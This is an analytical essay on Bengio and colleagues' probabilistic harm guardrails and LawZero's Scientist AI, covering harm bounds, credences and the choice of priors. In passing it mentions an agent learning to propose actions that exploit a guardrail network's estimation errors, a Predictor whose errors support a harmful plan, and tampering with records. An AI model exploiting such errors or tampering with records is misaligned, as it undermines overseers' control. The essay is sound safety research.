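The proof tracks the posterior weight of the true theory, which unlucky data can lower. Suppose an alarm sounds on half of all days according to the true theory and on 90 per cent of days according to a rival, and each theory starts with a weight of 50 per cent. Bayes's rule lowers the true theory's weight to 36 per cent after a day with an alarm and raises it to 83 per cent after a quiet day. The reciprocal of that weight starts at 2 and becomes 2.8 after an alarm or 1.2 after a quiet day. Its average is still 2, because the two kinds of day are equally likely on the true theory.

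Something similar is true for any set of theories. One divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average, however the data depend on the past. A quantity of this kind is a *supermartingale*, and another example is a gambler's fortune in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts such a game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a million dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make a profit on average by playing until then. In the same way, the true theory has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever losing all but a millionth of its starting weight. In general,

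posterior weight of τ\* ≥ δ × prior weight of τ\*

at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues also show that one can't do much better in general. In their example, the first observation cuts the true theory's weight by about this much with probability δ. The weight never recovers, because the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

The other step is to decide which theories count as plausible. Rank them by posterior weight, and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. In the table, an α of 1 per cent keeps the first two theories and an α of 0.01 per cent keeps all three. Because the combined weight never exceeds 1, any theory with a weight of at least α stays in. So if

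α < δ × prior weight of τ\*,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every time and every action x,

P(harm | x, τ\*, Z) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, Z) among the theories that α keeps.

This is Proposition 4.5. Its central step adapts a theorem from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which shows that the true model of a human demonstrator is likely to stay among an imitator's top models.

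### Credence, chance and frequency in one bound

Bengio and colleagues write the weights and the harm probabilities with the same letter P, although they have different functions in the result.

| Probability | What it measures | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and posterior weights | How plausible a theory is before and after the data | Credence |
| Probability of harm on the true theory | How likely the action is to cause harm in the actual world | Chance |
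| Probability of harm on another theory | How likely harm would be if that theory were true | What the chance would be |
| 1 − δ | How often the true theory would produce data for which the bound never fails | Hypothetical frequency |

The weights look like credences, though this leaves open who, if anyone, holds them. The harm probability under the true theory does not depend on which prior the designers chose.

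If the world were restarted many times with the same true theory and the same prior, the controller would see different data each time, and in at least a share 1 − δ of these histories the true theory would never drop out of the plausible set. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, used the same argument to estimate the contents of an urn from balls drawn one at a time. They calculated with priors and posteriors, but insisted that readers take their probability statements "in the frequentist sense". A bad prior widens their range of plausible answers without making it less reliable.

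Researchers can check such a claim in a simulation by counting. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a test in a small grid of squares, where the experimenters knew the true risk of entering a forbidden area. They computed 95 per cent certificates from 100 datasets, and the true risk was below the certified limit every time. The certificates were also very cautious. At one sample size, the limit averaged 7.6 per cent and the true risk averaged 0.2 per cent. Checking a δ of one in a million this way would take millions of datasets, but a real grid controller produces only one.

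A regulator wants to know whether the bound holds in the actual history. Before any data arrive, Lewis's Principal Principle implies that someone who knows only that the bound fails in at most one history in a million should have a credence of at most one in a million that it will fail in this one. But this works only for someone who is sure that the true theory's prior weight is large enough.

### From one action to one year

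Suppose the designers want a δ of one in a million and believe that the true theory has a prior weight of at least 0.001. Then α must be below one in a billion. Even if one theory has half the posterior weight, up to 500 million others could each have a billionth and stay in the plausible set. For each action, the controller would need the highest harm probability in that set.

Prior weights add up to 1, so at most 1,000 theories can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and the designers are assuming that the true theory is one of them. If those theories together have 99 per cent of the prior weight, anyone who shares this prior should have a credence of 1 per cent, or 10,000 times δ, that the guarantee doesn't apply.

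Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid having to guess the true theory's weight by dropping a theory only when its weight has fallen from its starting value by the chosen factor, in this case a million. But a far-fetched theory on which every action ends in disaster then stays in until the data have reduced its weight that much. The α rule can ignore such a theory because its weight is small, but it would also ignore the true theory if that were equally far-fetched.

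The bound also applies to one action at a time, while the grid certificate sets a limit per year. A controller that acts every half minute takes about a million actions a year. If each has a harm probability of at most C, the probability of any harm in the year is at most a million times C. To keep that yearly figure within one in a million, C must be at most one in a trillion. *AI Harness* (2026) uses the same sum to analyse AI agents. It notes that the sum doesn't require errors to be independent, and that a constant risk per step, however small, gives no guarantee over unlimited time.

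The possibility that the bound itself fails comes on top of this. Over n actions,

P(harm) ≤ δ + n × C.

If δ is one in a million and C is one in a trillion, the first year's total is two in a million, twice the certified limit. The designers could meet the limit by halving both numbers. Over fifty years, the original numbers give a total of 51 in a million, with 50 from the actions and one from δ. Since δ covers the whole history, it is not a yearly probability, and in this respect it resembles the engineer's credence in a permanent software flaw.

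One in a trillion is an extremely strict limit. A theory with a billionth of the posterior weight could block an action by giving it a harm probability of two in a trillion. Averaging over the theories would not always prevent this. If the action is certain to cause harm on a theory with a billionth of the weight, that theory alone raises the average to one in a billion, a thousand times the limit. A controller held to this limit would probably do almost nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design with one limit for each answer that a system releases and another for its whole deployment. The designers of a particular system must show how the two limits are related.

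### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine, or *bandit*, with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has one hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both its list and the hidden list have a 1. Individual rewards follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists counts as a theory, and all the theories have equal prior weight.

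The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest rewards are the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent tends to choose arms from which it expects high rewards. Before each pull, a *guardrail* rejects every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails, at several limits.

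| Estimate that the guardrail uses | Explosions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True probability ("cheating") | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few, because it rejects almost every arm | Low |
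| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |

With an intermediate α, the rule from Proposition 4.5 did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging in this game.

The cheating guardrail used the true probabilities and still allowed many explosions. If each pull has a 10 per cent probability of harm, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 per cent.

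Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound in Proposition 4.5 held when the agent pulled arms at random and nothing could stop an episode early. The guaranteed rate is 1 minus the ratio of α to the true theory's prior weight. This is about 90 per cent for an α of one in 10,000, and there is no guarantee for any α above 1/1,024. When α was large, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but it was usually too low for arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. The high overall rate came from safer arms, where a guardrail matters less. These underestimates don't contradict the proposition, which guarantees nothing for so large an α, but they show that an overall success rate can be a poor measure of safety.

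None of this tests a guarantee at a δ of one in a million, which would require an α just under one in a billion. At that α, a theory that is wrong by one unit about an arm's average reward would typically need about 41 pulls of that arm to drop out of the plausible set, but an episode has only 25.

### If the true theory is missing

The results all assume that the true theory is in the set. If it isn't, the posterior can fail to settle, as Bengio and colleagues show with a fair coin and a prior that gives all its weight to two wrong theories. If heads has a probability of 90 per cent on one theory and 10 per cent on the other, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 1,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 32 heads or tails makes the odds about 10³⁰ to one in favour of one of the wrong theories. Given enough time, the posterior swings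 back and forth between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

Suppose heads means harm and there have been more tails so far. Even with an α of one in a billion, only the 10 per cent theory remains. The guardrail's upper bound on the probability of harm is then 10 per cent, although the true probability is 50 per cent, and more tosses don't correct the error.

If the data come from an unchanging source, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the data best. But a theory can predict thousands of ordinary days on the grid very well and still be wrong about the one sequence of commands that blacks out a city.

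Whether a "true harm probability" still exists in such a case depends on what a probability is. On the propensity reading it does exist, because the grid has some tendency to black out even if no theory in the set describes it correctly. Ramsey and de Finetti would deny that there was ever a true probability to bound. They could use the calculation only to see how high the risk is under any theory they take seriously.

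In a deterministic world, the exact true theory would give every action a harm probability of zero or one. If that theory were in the set and α were small enough, the guardrail would almost certainly block every harmful action. Nobody could write such a theory down, so engineers would have to use a coarser description of the grid. The "true" theory could then only be the one with the right chances, in List and Pivato's sense, at that level of description.

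The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that assuming the set contains the true theory makes the guarantee circular, because confirming this would require checking that the system has an adequate model of the world, which was the original safety problem. "Circular" is too strong, because it can be easier to know that a long list contains the right answer than to know which answer it is. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* accordingly assumes a sufficiently broad prior.

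A long list, though, forces the guardrail to consider even more remote dangers. If a million theories are weighted equally, each has a prior weight of one in a million, so a δ of one in a million requires an α below one in a trillion. If the designers shorten the list to make the guardrail usable, they are more likely to leave out the true theory. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior. The proofs also require that the theories can be numbered one by one. If a theory contains an unknown failure rate that could take any value, each exact value has a prior weight of zero, and rounding the values will usually leave the true one off the list.

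Sometimes the data can't distinguish the true theory from a false one, even when the true theory is in the set. For example, harm might mean a blackout on one theory and a blackout that appears in the records on another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both very probably remain under Proposition 4.5. If tampering with the records counts as harm on the true theory, the guardrail could then block the first attempt.

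### What the authors leave open

Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before anyone could use such a guardrail. One is excessive caution. The propositions ensure that the estimate is rarely too low, but it could be far too high, since some simple theory that fits the data may always make a harmless action look dangerous. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had described an agent that plans for the worst case and can hand decisions to a mentor. In theory, this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over a decision.

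Three of the problems are computational. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for realistic theories, search all plausible theories for the most cautious one before each action, or handle a complete theory of the world. The paper proposes training neural networks for the first two tasks and, for the third, looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. Another problem is translating a description of harm in ordinary language into something that has a definite probability under each theory.

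The last problem is that a neural network's estimates will contain errors, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. For the grid certificate, the network would have to distinguish a risk of one in a trillion from a risk of ten in a trillion. Bengio argues that more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the true posterior without more data, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But even a perfectly calculated posterior can favour a wrong theory, as it does for the fair coin.

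In the forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that the hard part is obtaining a system that can calculate the posteriors. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a formal proof of safety. A regulator could check the proofs by computer, but would still have to judge whether the true theory's prior weight was at least 0.001.

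## LawZero's Scientist AI: whose beliefs the machine computes

The harm bound of 2024 depends on posterior weights that nobody can calculate for a realistic system. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that Bengio co-leads, wants to train a neural network to estimate such posteriors. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues describe the core of its "Scientist AI", a *Predictor* that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability. A guardrail could query it for the probability that a switching command will black out a city. The answer would look like a degree of belief, but it is not obvious whose belief it would be.

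### From text to a posterior

The Predictor learns from statements marked as either *factual* or *communication acts*. Factual statements record direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Almost all other statements are communication acts, which record that someone said something, with the source and date. "The relay passed its test" would usually enter the data as "The technician wrote on 3 May that the relay passed its test", which can be true even if the relay is broken.

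The Predictor then has to explain why the technician wrote this. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses, and one of them must always be that the claim is true. Suppose the relay has a 90 per cent probability of working before the report arrives. Technicians report a pass for 95 per cent of working relays, but also for half of broken ones, because they sometimes skip the test. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the relay is broken is now

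0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 5.5 per cent.

A system that took the report as fact would have put it at zero. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio used the example of people who say the Earth is flat. The model need not come to believe them, however many there are, because psychology and culture explain their claims better than a flat Earth would.

The full calculation works in the same way but covers every statement at once. It starts from a prior, P₀, over causal models, which are computer programs that describe how each fact about the world depends on others. Shorter programs get more weight. If Dₙ is the dataset of n statements, the posterior is

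Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of y given x and all the data. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly. The network, Q, approximates it, and training reduces a penalty that reaches zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every question.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it aims to approximate Pₙ and its answers aren't influenced by any preference about their effects. They define safety relative to Pₙ, not to the unknown true probabilities. They write that whether Pₙ reflects the real hazards is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". If the data contain no evidence that relays fail in hot summers, for example, Pₙ might give a blackout a probability of one in a million when its chance is one in a hundred. An honest Predictor that approximated Pₙ perfectly would then give the same wrong answer.

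### The designers or an ideal reasoner

Once the prior and the data are fixed, Pₙ has a definite value even if nobody computes it. Bengio and colleagues point out that "Pₙ of a blackout is below one in a million" is then a mathematical claim, and so either true or false. But a credence is a degree of belief that some believer holds, and no person holds this one.

The designers are the most obvious candidates for holding these beliefs, since they chose the prior and the data. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished what people are committed to believing from what they manage to believe. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Designers who accept P₀ and Dₙ would likewise be committed to Pₙ.

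This works only if the prior expresses the designers' own opinion, which is unlikely. If the relay had started with a 50 per cent probability of working, the same report would leave a 34 per cent probability that it was broken. An engineer who knew relays could say which starting probability was better, but a prior based on program length doesn't come from anyone's knowledge of relays. The designers also know things that are not in the data. If Pₙ gave a national blackout next week a probability of 90 per cent, they would probably look for a bug before believing it.

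The statistician I. J. Good recommended using such reactions to test a prior. You imagine some data, calculate the posterior, and change the prior if the result is unacceptable. Designers could do this for a few thousand questions, but the Predictor has to answer far more.

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published posthumously in 2003, E. T. Jaynes replaced the human believer with an imagined robot. The robot must represent plausibility by numbers, agree with common sense, use all the relevant evidence, and give the same answer whenever it has the same information. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from these requirements. On this view, Pₙ is what the robot would believe after reading the data. This suits the Scientist AI, which is an attempt to build something like Jaynes's robot, and it explains how Q can be wrong about Pₙ.

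But a robot that starts with a probability of 90 per cent for the relay and one that starts with 50 per cent can both follow the rules perfectly. Jaynes thought that further principles would determine the starting probability, and one proposed principle is to favour short programs. Unless some such principle is right, ideal reasoners can have different posteriors, and Pₙ is the posterior only of one that shares the designers' prior.

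### Bets and stakes

LawZero's language suggests that the beliefs are the machine's. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio describes a system that will "report its beliefs honestly". Since the machine only approximates Pₙ, any credence it has must be Q, but whether it has one depends on what a credence is.

Ramsey tied credence to action in 1926, and betting was only one of his examples. He also imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The less sure the traveller is, the further it is worth walking to ask. Say that reaching the right place is worth r, reaching the wrong one is worth w, and the longest walk the traveller would accept costs f. The traveller's credence in the chosen road is then

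p = 1 − f / (r − w),

because asking removes a probability of 1 − p of losing r − w. If the right place is worth 10 more than the wrong one and the traveller would accept a walk that costs at most 1, the credence is 90 per cent.

The Predictor fails this test by design. Bengio and colleagues call it *disinterested* because its training gives it no stake in what happens in the world. Such a system would have no reason to cross the field, however unsure it was, because r equals w and the formula divides by zero.

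De Finetti later used penalties as well as bets. A forecaster who states a probability p pays (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of c expects to pay

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p²,

which is lowest when p equals c, so the forecaster does best by stating the true credence. Training also penalises a network for bad answers, but the network does not choose its answers in order to avoid the penalty. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters afterwards, much as an engineer recalibrates a thermometer.

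A better reply is that the Predictor is part of a larger system. The guardrail blocks a command if the estimated harm is too high, so the Predictor and guardrail together act on the estimate. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) similarly thinks that belief is "bound up with behaviour", and that the word becomes more appropriate for language models as developers build a bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next word, into more sophisticated systems. But the guardrail's stakes still come from its designers, who decide what counts as harm and how much of it to allow.

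### Credences in language models

Researchers often attribute confidence to language models. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers generally mean this in the mentalist sense, in which a credence is a real mental state that helps to cause someone's choices. Behaviourists instead take a credence to be a summary of those choices, as in the betting account. Keeling and Street think language models may plausibly have such mental states, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current methods would measure them.

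One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask it a question many times and count the answers. Another is to read off the probability the model gives the word "yes". Both results depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the output is. It raises each word's probability to the power of 1/temperature and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "yes" has 75 per cent and "no" 25 per cent at a temperature of 1, "yes" gets 90 per cent at 0.5 and 63 per cent at 2. The network is the same each time, so these figures can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but even then they know of no mechanism that would make the answers match a credence. It is also unclear how to count words such as "probably" and "perhaps".

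The Predictor avoids the problem with words because it gives a probability to a whole statement. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge that it can't express in statements. If so, Q might not be the machine's real credence.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a different reason to doubt that language models have beliefs. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in something merely imagined. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it matches the text, true or not, so its internal states may not be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding truthful answers in training can change this. The Predictor is a borderline case. Even if the relay is broken, Q incurs no training penalty for putting the probability of that at 5.5 per cent, because the answer equals Pₙ. But a careful engineer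 with the same evidence might give the same answer, and the engineer certainly has credences.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is the hardest for the Predictor to meet, because on its own it uses its probabilities only to calculate other probabilities.

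The best evidence for machine credences comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked three questions about probability and 13 that called for a decision. Some decisions were bets that gained r points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Such a bet is worth taking if

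p > 1 / (r + 1).

A model that accepts the bet at nine points but refuses it at four therefore acts as if its credence were between 10 and 20 per cent.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Asking the best models directly for a probability gave over 90 per cent of this predictive power. Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for acting when the same decision was described as a bet.

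Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their results support the claim that the models have credences in the behaviourist sense, at least for ordinary probabilities. The lowest threshold they tested was 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times the limit in the grid certificate, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a model would act differently on a probability of one in a million than on one in a thousand.

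They also found that a credence can belong to one run of a model more than to the model itself. They had two models start reasoning about the same case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability several times after each start. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but its answers may also vary because it can average over explanations that it samples.

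Credences should also be coherent, because De Finetti proved that coherent credences always avoid a sure loss like the one on the blackout tickets. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a trader can even spread the bets that guarantee such a loss over separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used De Finetti's theorem to test 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. One model assigned probabilities of 40 and 38.33 per cent to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67 per cent to the two ranges combined, instead of 78.33.

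The average sure profit was 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for the most coherent model and 20 per cent for the least. Even for the most coherent model, on average, at least one stated probability would have to move by 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 times one in a million, to make the set coherent. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they tested the models' answers, which may not reflect "true" beliefs. LawZero's training is supposed to reduce such inconsistencies, but Bengio and colleagues don't expect Q ever to be perfectly consistent.

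A Predictor with a guardrail could thus have credences in the behaviourist sense. But these would be the values of Q, and the paper's safety claims are relative to Pₙ.

### Whoever acts on the number

Michael Goldstein, a statistician at Durham University, has addressed a similar question in studies that use large computer models, such as those of oil reservoirs and the climate. These studies combine simulations with several experts' judgements, and can produce a probability that none of the experts held. Goldstein argues that such a number needs an owner, someone who has considered how the calculation might be wrong and accepts the result as a personal judgement.

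The owner may first have to adjust the number for model error. Suppose the Predictor puts the probability of a blackout this year at one in a million. A regulator who is 99 per cent sure of that figure, and would put the risk at one in 1,000 if it is wrong, should have a credence of about 11 in a million. Unlike the Predictor's figure, this credence is held by a person who has something at stake and can be asked to defend it.

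But a controller that acts every half minute needs 2,880 probabilities a day, and nobody can consider each one. A regulator can only decide in advance to rely on them. That decision expresses the regulator's credence about how often the Predictor is wrong, but nobody holds the individual probabilities as their own credences.

### A posterior that belongs to nobody

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi deny that a posterior has to be anyone's belief. In a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, they treated the prior as one of a model's assumptions and the posterior as a consequence of those assumptions. They said statisticians should simulate data from the fitted model, compare them with the real data, and change the model if the two don't match. On this view, the 5.5 per cent for the relay need not be anyone's belief, any more than the stress that an engineer's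 software calculates for a beam.

This fits the way Bengio and colleagues use Pₙ as a fixed target for Q. It fits less well with their assumption that at least one of the causal models is correct, which they defend by arguing that programs can express every known scientific model. Gelman and Shalizi think statisticians usually know their models are false before they start, so a model's posterior weight can't be a degree of belief that it is true.

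Their method of checking is also weakest for rare events. A model that assigns a blackout a yearly probability of one in a million instead of one in 10,000 will produce simulated years that look just like the real ones. The designers therefore need another reason to let a guardrail act on such numbers, and that reason will depend partly on somebody's judgement about the prior and the data.

Pₙ is a mathematical quantity, so it needs no believer, as Gelman and Shalizi argue, but Goldstein is right that someone must hold a credence before Pₙ can justify running a power grid. A certificate based on the Scientist AI should name that person or body and state their credence after allowing for errors in Pₙ and Q.

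### The share of training runs that go wrong

The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on a different probability, the share of training runs that produce a *dangerous* Predictor. Training involves random choices, and Bengio and colleagues worry that some runs could produce a dangerous network, one whose errors together support a harmful plan, for example by underestimating the risk of every step in it.

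They sort all possible networks into bands by the size of their training penalty, which measures how far they are from Pₙ. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

share of runs with a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

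If C_bad is 1,000 and R_shell is one in a trillion, the bound is one in a billion. This table shows why the bound holds, using three bands and invented figures.

| Distance from Pₙ | Dangerous share before training | Highest possible share after training | Trained networks in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 in a trillion | 0.1 in a billion | 90% |
| Medium | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 9% |
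| Large | 0.5 in a trillion | 0.5 in a billion | 1% |

Weighting the third column by the fourth gives a total of at most 0.185 in a billion. The theorem uses the worst band for all networks, so its bound holds no matter how training distributes them across the bands.

The one-in-a-billion figure describes the training process. If LawZero could repeat the training a billion times with different random choices, it should expect at most one dangerous Predictor. The figure is therefore a hypothetical frequency or a propensity, and need not be anyone's degree of belief. But the definition of "dangerous" uses Pₙ to determine how much harm a Predictor would cause. If Pₙ doesn't account for the hot summers, a Predictor whose answers cause blackouts during them could count as safe in every run.

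The number is not a yearly rate of harm either. Training determines whether a network is dangerous, so the risk does not accumulate while a company keeps using the same network. But if the company trains 1,000 different networks, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be as high as one in a million.

A Predictor that isn't dangerous can also add to the risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), when the system releases answers through the guardrail with the odds when it releases none. The Predictor is dangerous if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a limit, A_safe. Suppose a blackout has a probability of one in 1,000 over the ten years without any answers, and the designers set A_safe at 0.1. The answers can then multiply the odds by up to e^0.1, or about 1.105, which raises the probability by about 105 in a million. The average increase per year is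 more than ten times the grid certificate's yearly limit, and the ten-year increase is about 105,000 times the bound on dangerous training runs.

The designers must also set a floor for very small probabilities, because the logarithm has no finite value at zero. They treat any probability below the floor as equal to it. With a floor of one in 1,000, a rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 would count as no rise.

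Nobody knows the real values of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1 per cent of networks make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

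The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and in the example the result depends heavily on whether they are. The same network judges all 10,000 replies, so one misconception about vulnerable users could cause every error, just as one tsunami disabled the generators at Fukushima. The share of dangerous networks might then be close to 1 per cent. The design requires training to include enough questions of this kind to penalise such a misconception. But Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors come from changes to the network that barely affect the penalty.

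They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a network for its effects on the world, and so does not directly favour dangerous networks. Being dangerous could still happen to correlate with something that training does favour. If C_bad were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. Researchers could refute a low value of R_shell by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Sampling is also difficult, because random parameters almost never produce a network that predicts well.

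For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that does not use it. With enough computing power, Q approaches Pₙ, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that used Pₙ. This result does not protect against a dangerous network partway through training, and it still assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk within A_safe.

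## Impersonal priors: reactor failure data and program length

If a public rule set the prior behind a number like Pₙ, any two analysts with the same data would have to report the same probability of harm, whatever they believed. Reactor analysts already use such rules for equipment that has rarely or never failed. Bengio has proposed another such rule for theories of the world, based on how long a description each theory needs.

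### No harm in T years

Suppose controllers of one type have run for a total of T years without a blackout, and that blackouts occur at random at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year. The probability of this clean record is then exp(−λT). The record is strong evidence against rates far above 1/T, but it is little help in choosing between rates far below 1/T. To get a single estimate, an analyst multiplies exp(−λT) by a prior over λ, rescales the product so that it integrates to 1, and takes the mean of λ.

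The simplest prior is *flat* in the rate, which means that equal ranges of λ get equal weight. The mean is then 1/T.

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a different rule, which is to find a scale on which the data are equally precise everywhere and make the prior flat on that scale. For counts of accidents, that scale is the square root. If a fleet averages 100 failures a year, the count typically varies by about 10, and if it averages 10,000, by about 100. The square root of the count varies by about 0.5 in both cases. The *Jeffreys prior* is therefore flat in the square root of the rate. It gives more weight to low rates than the flat prior does, and the mean is 1/(2T).

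An analyst might also make the prior flat in the logarithm of the rate, so that every tenfold range gets the same weight. The clean record rules out the ranges far above 1/T, but infinitely many lie below it, and their total weight is infinite. The calculation therefore gives no proper posterior and no mean. The analyst can fix this by setting a floor, a lowest possible rate. After 1,000 clean years, a floor of one in a billion gives a mean of about 76 in a million, and a floor of one in a trillion gives about 50 in a million. The analyst can make the mean as small as desired by lowering the floor.

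| Prior | Mean after T clean years | Clean years for a mean of one in a million | Clean years to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the rate | 1/T | 1,000,000 | 3.0 million |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2T) | 500,000 | 1.9 million |
| Flat in the logarithm | none | none | none |

After 500,000 clean years, the controllers' posterior mean would just meet the limit under the Jeffreys prior but would be twice the limit under the flat prior.

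The choice matters so much because there have been no blackouts. After n blackouts, the mean is (n + 1)/T with the flat prior and (n + ½)/T with the Jeffreys prior, as if the analyst had added one blackout or half a blackout to the record. For n = 100, the two estimates differ by only 0.5 per cent. For n = 0, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A rarer harm is more likely to have no recorded cases, so the prior has most influence on the small probabilities that a safety certificate concerns. Kass and Wasserman (1996) warned in their review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when there are few data.

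### Atwood's half a failure

Atwood's 1994 report for the NRC, *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, showed that the Jeffreys prior can go badly wrong. The report studied an emergency system that pumps water into boiling-water reactors when the water level falls. Based on seven years of data, the system had an estimated 5.8 per cent probability of failing when needed. The customer wanted to know whether this probability had changed over time, so Atwood applied the Jeffreys prior to each year separately. The estimated failure probability for every year was higher than the seven-year average.

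For equipment that either works or fails on demand, the Jeffreys prior has a mean of one half and counts as half a failure in one trial. One way the system could fail was by being out of service for maintenance. This had happened on one of 63 occasions when a plant needed the system, so the estimated probability using the prior is 1.5/64, or 2.3 per cent. In 1993 there were only two such occasions, and the system was in service both times. The estimate from that year alone is 0.5/3, or 17 per cent.

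Atwood thought a prior from a formula was ideal for defending a risk study against "people with various agendas", but not for getting realistic answers. The *constrained noninformative prior* is a compromise. The analyst chooses a realistic mean, and the prior is otherwise as flat as possible on Jeffreys's scale. For an accident rate with a chosen mean m, this prior is worth half an accident in 1/(2m) years. After n accidents in T years, the posterior mean is

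(n + ½) / (T + 1/(2m)).

Atwood used the corresponding prior for failures on demand and set its means from the seven-year data. The yearly estimates were then close to the average, and Atwood noted that the customer could now see them without asking about "unreasonably large numbers". The NRC's 2003 handbook on estimating failure rates, NUREG/CR-6823, covers both the Jeffreys prior and the constrained prior.

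The prior works well for pumps, because records of similar pumps suggest a mean. It would be dangerous for the grid controller. If the designers set m at one in a million, they meet the limit before the controller has run for a day, and the prior carries as much weight as 500,000 years of operation. A thousand years without a blackout would lower the mean by only 0.2 per cent, and a blackout in the fifth year would raise it to only 3 in a million. After the same blackout, a regulator who began with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the real rate was one in 100 should expect a rate of about 0.9 per cent per year. That is some 3,000 times higher.

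Although its name suggests otherwise, the constrained prior contains a very confident opinion about the rate. It gives rates more than ten times the chosen mean a probability of 0.16 per cent. If the mean is one in a million, rates above one in 100 have a probability of less than 10^−2,000. An analyst who uses this prior is therefore practically certain that the chosen mean is not too low by a factor of 10,000, and no formula justifies that certainty.

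### Shorter programs get more weight

A failure rate is a single number, but the Scientist AI needs a prior over theories of every kind. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests giving each theory a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of its description in bits.

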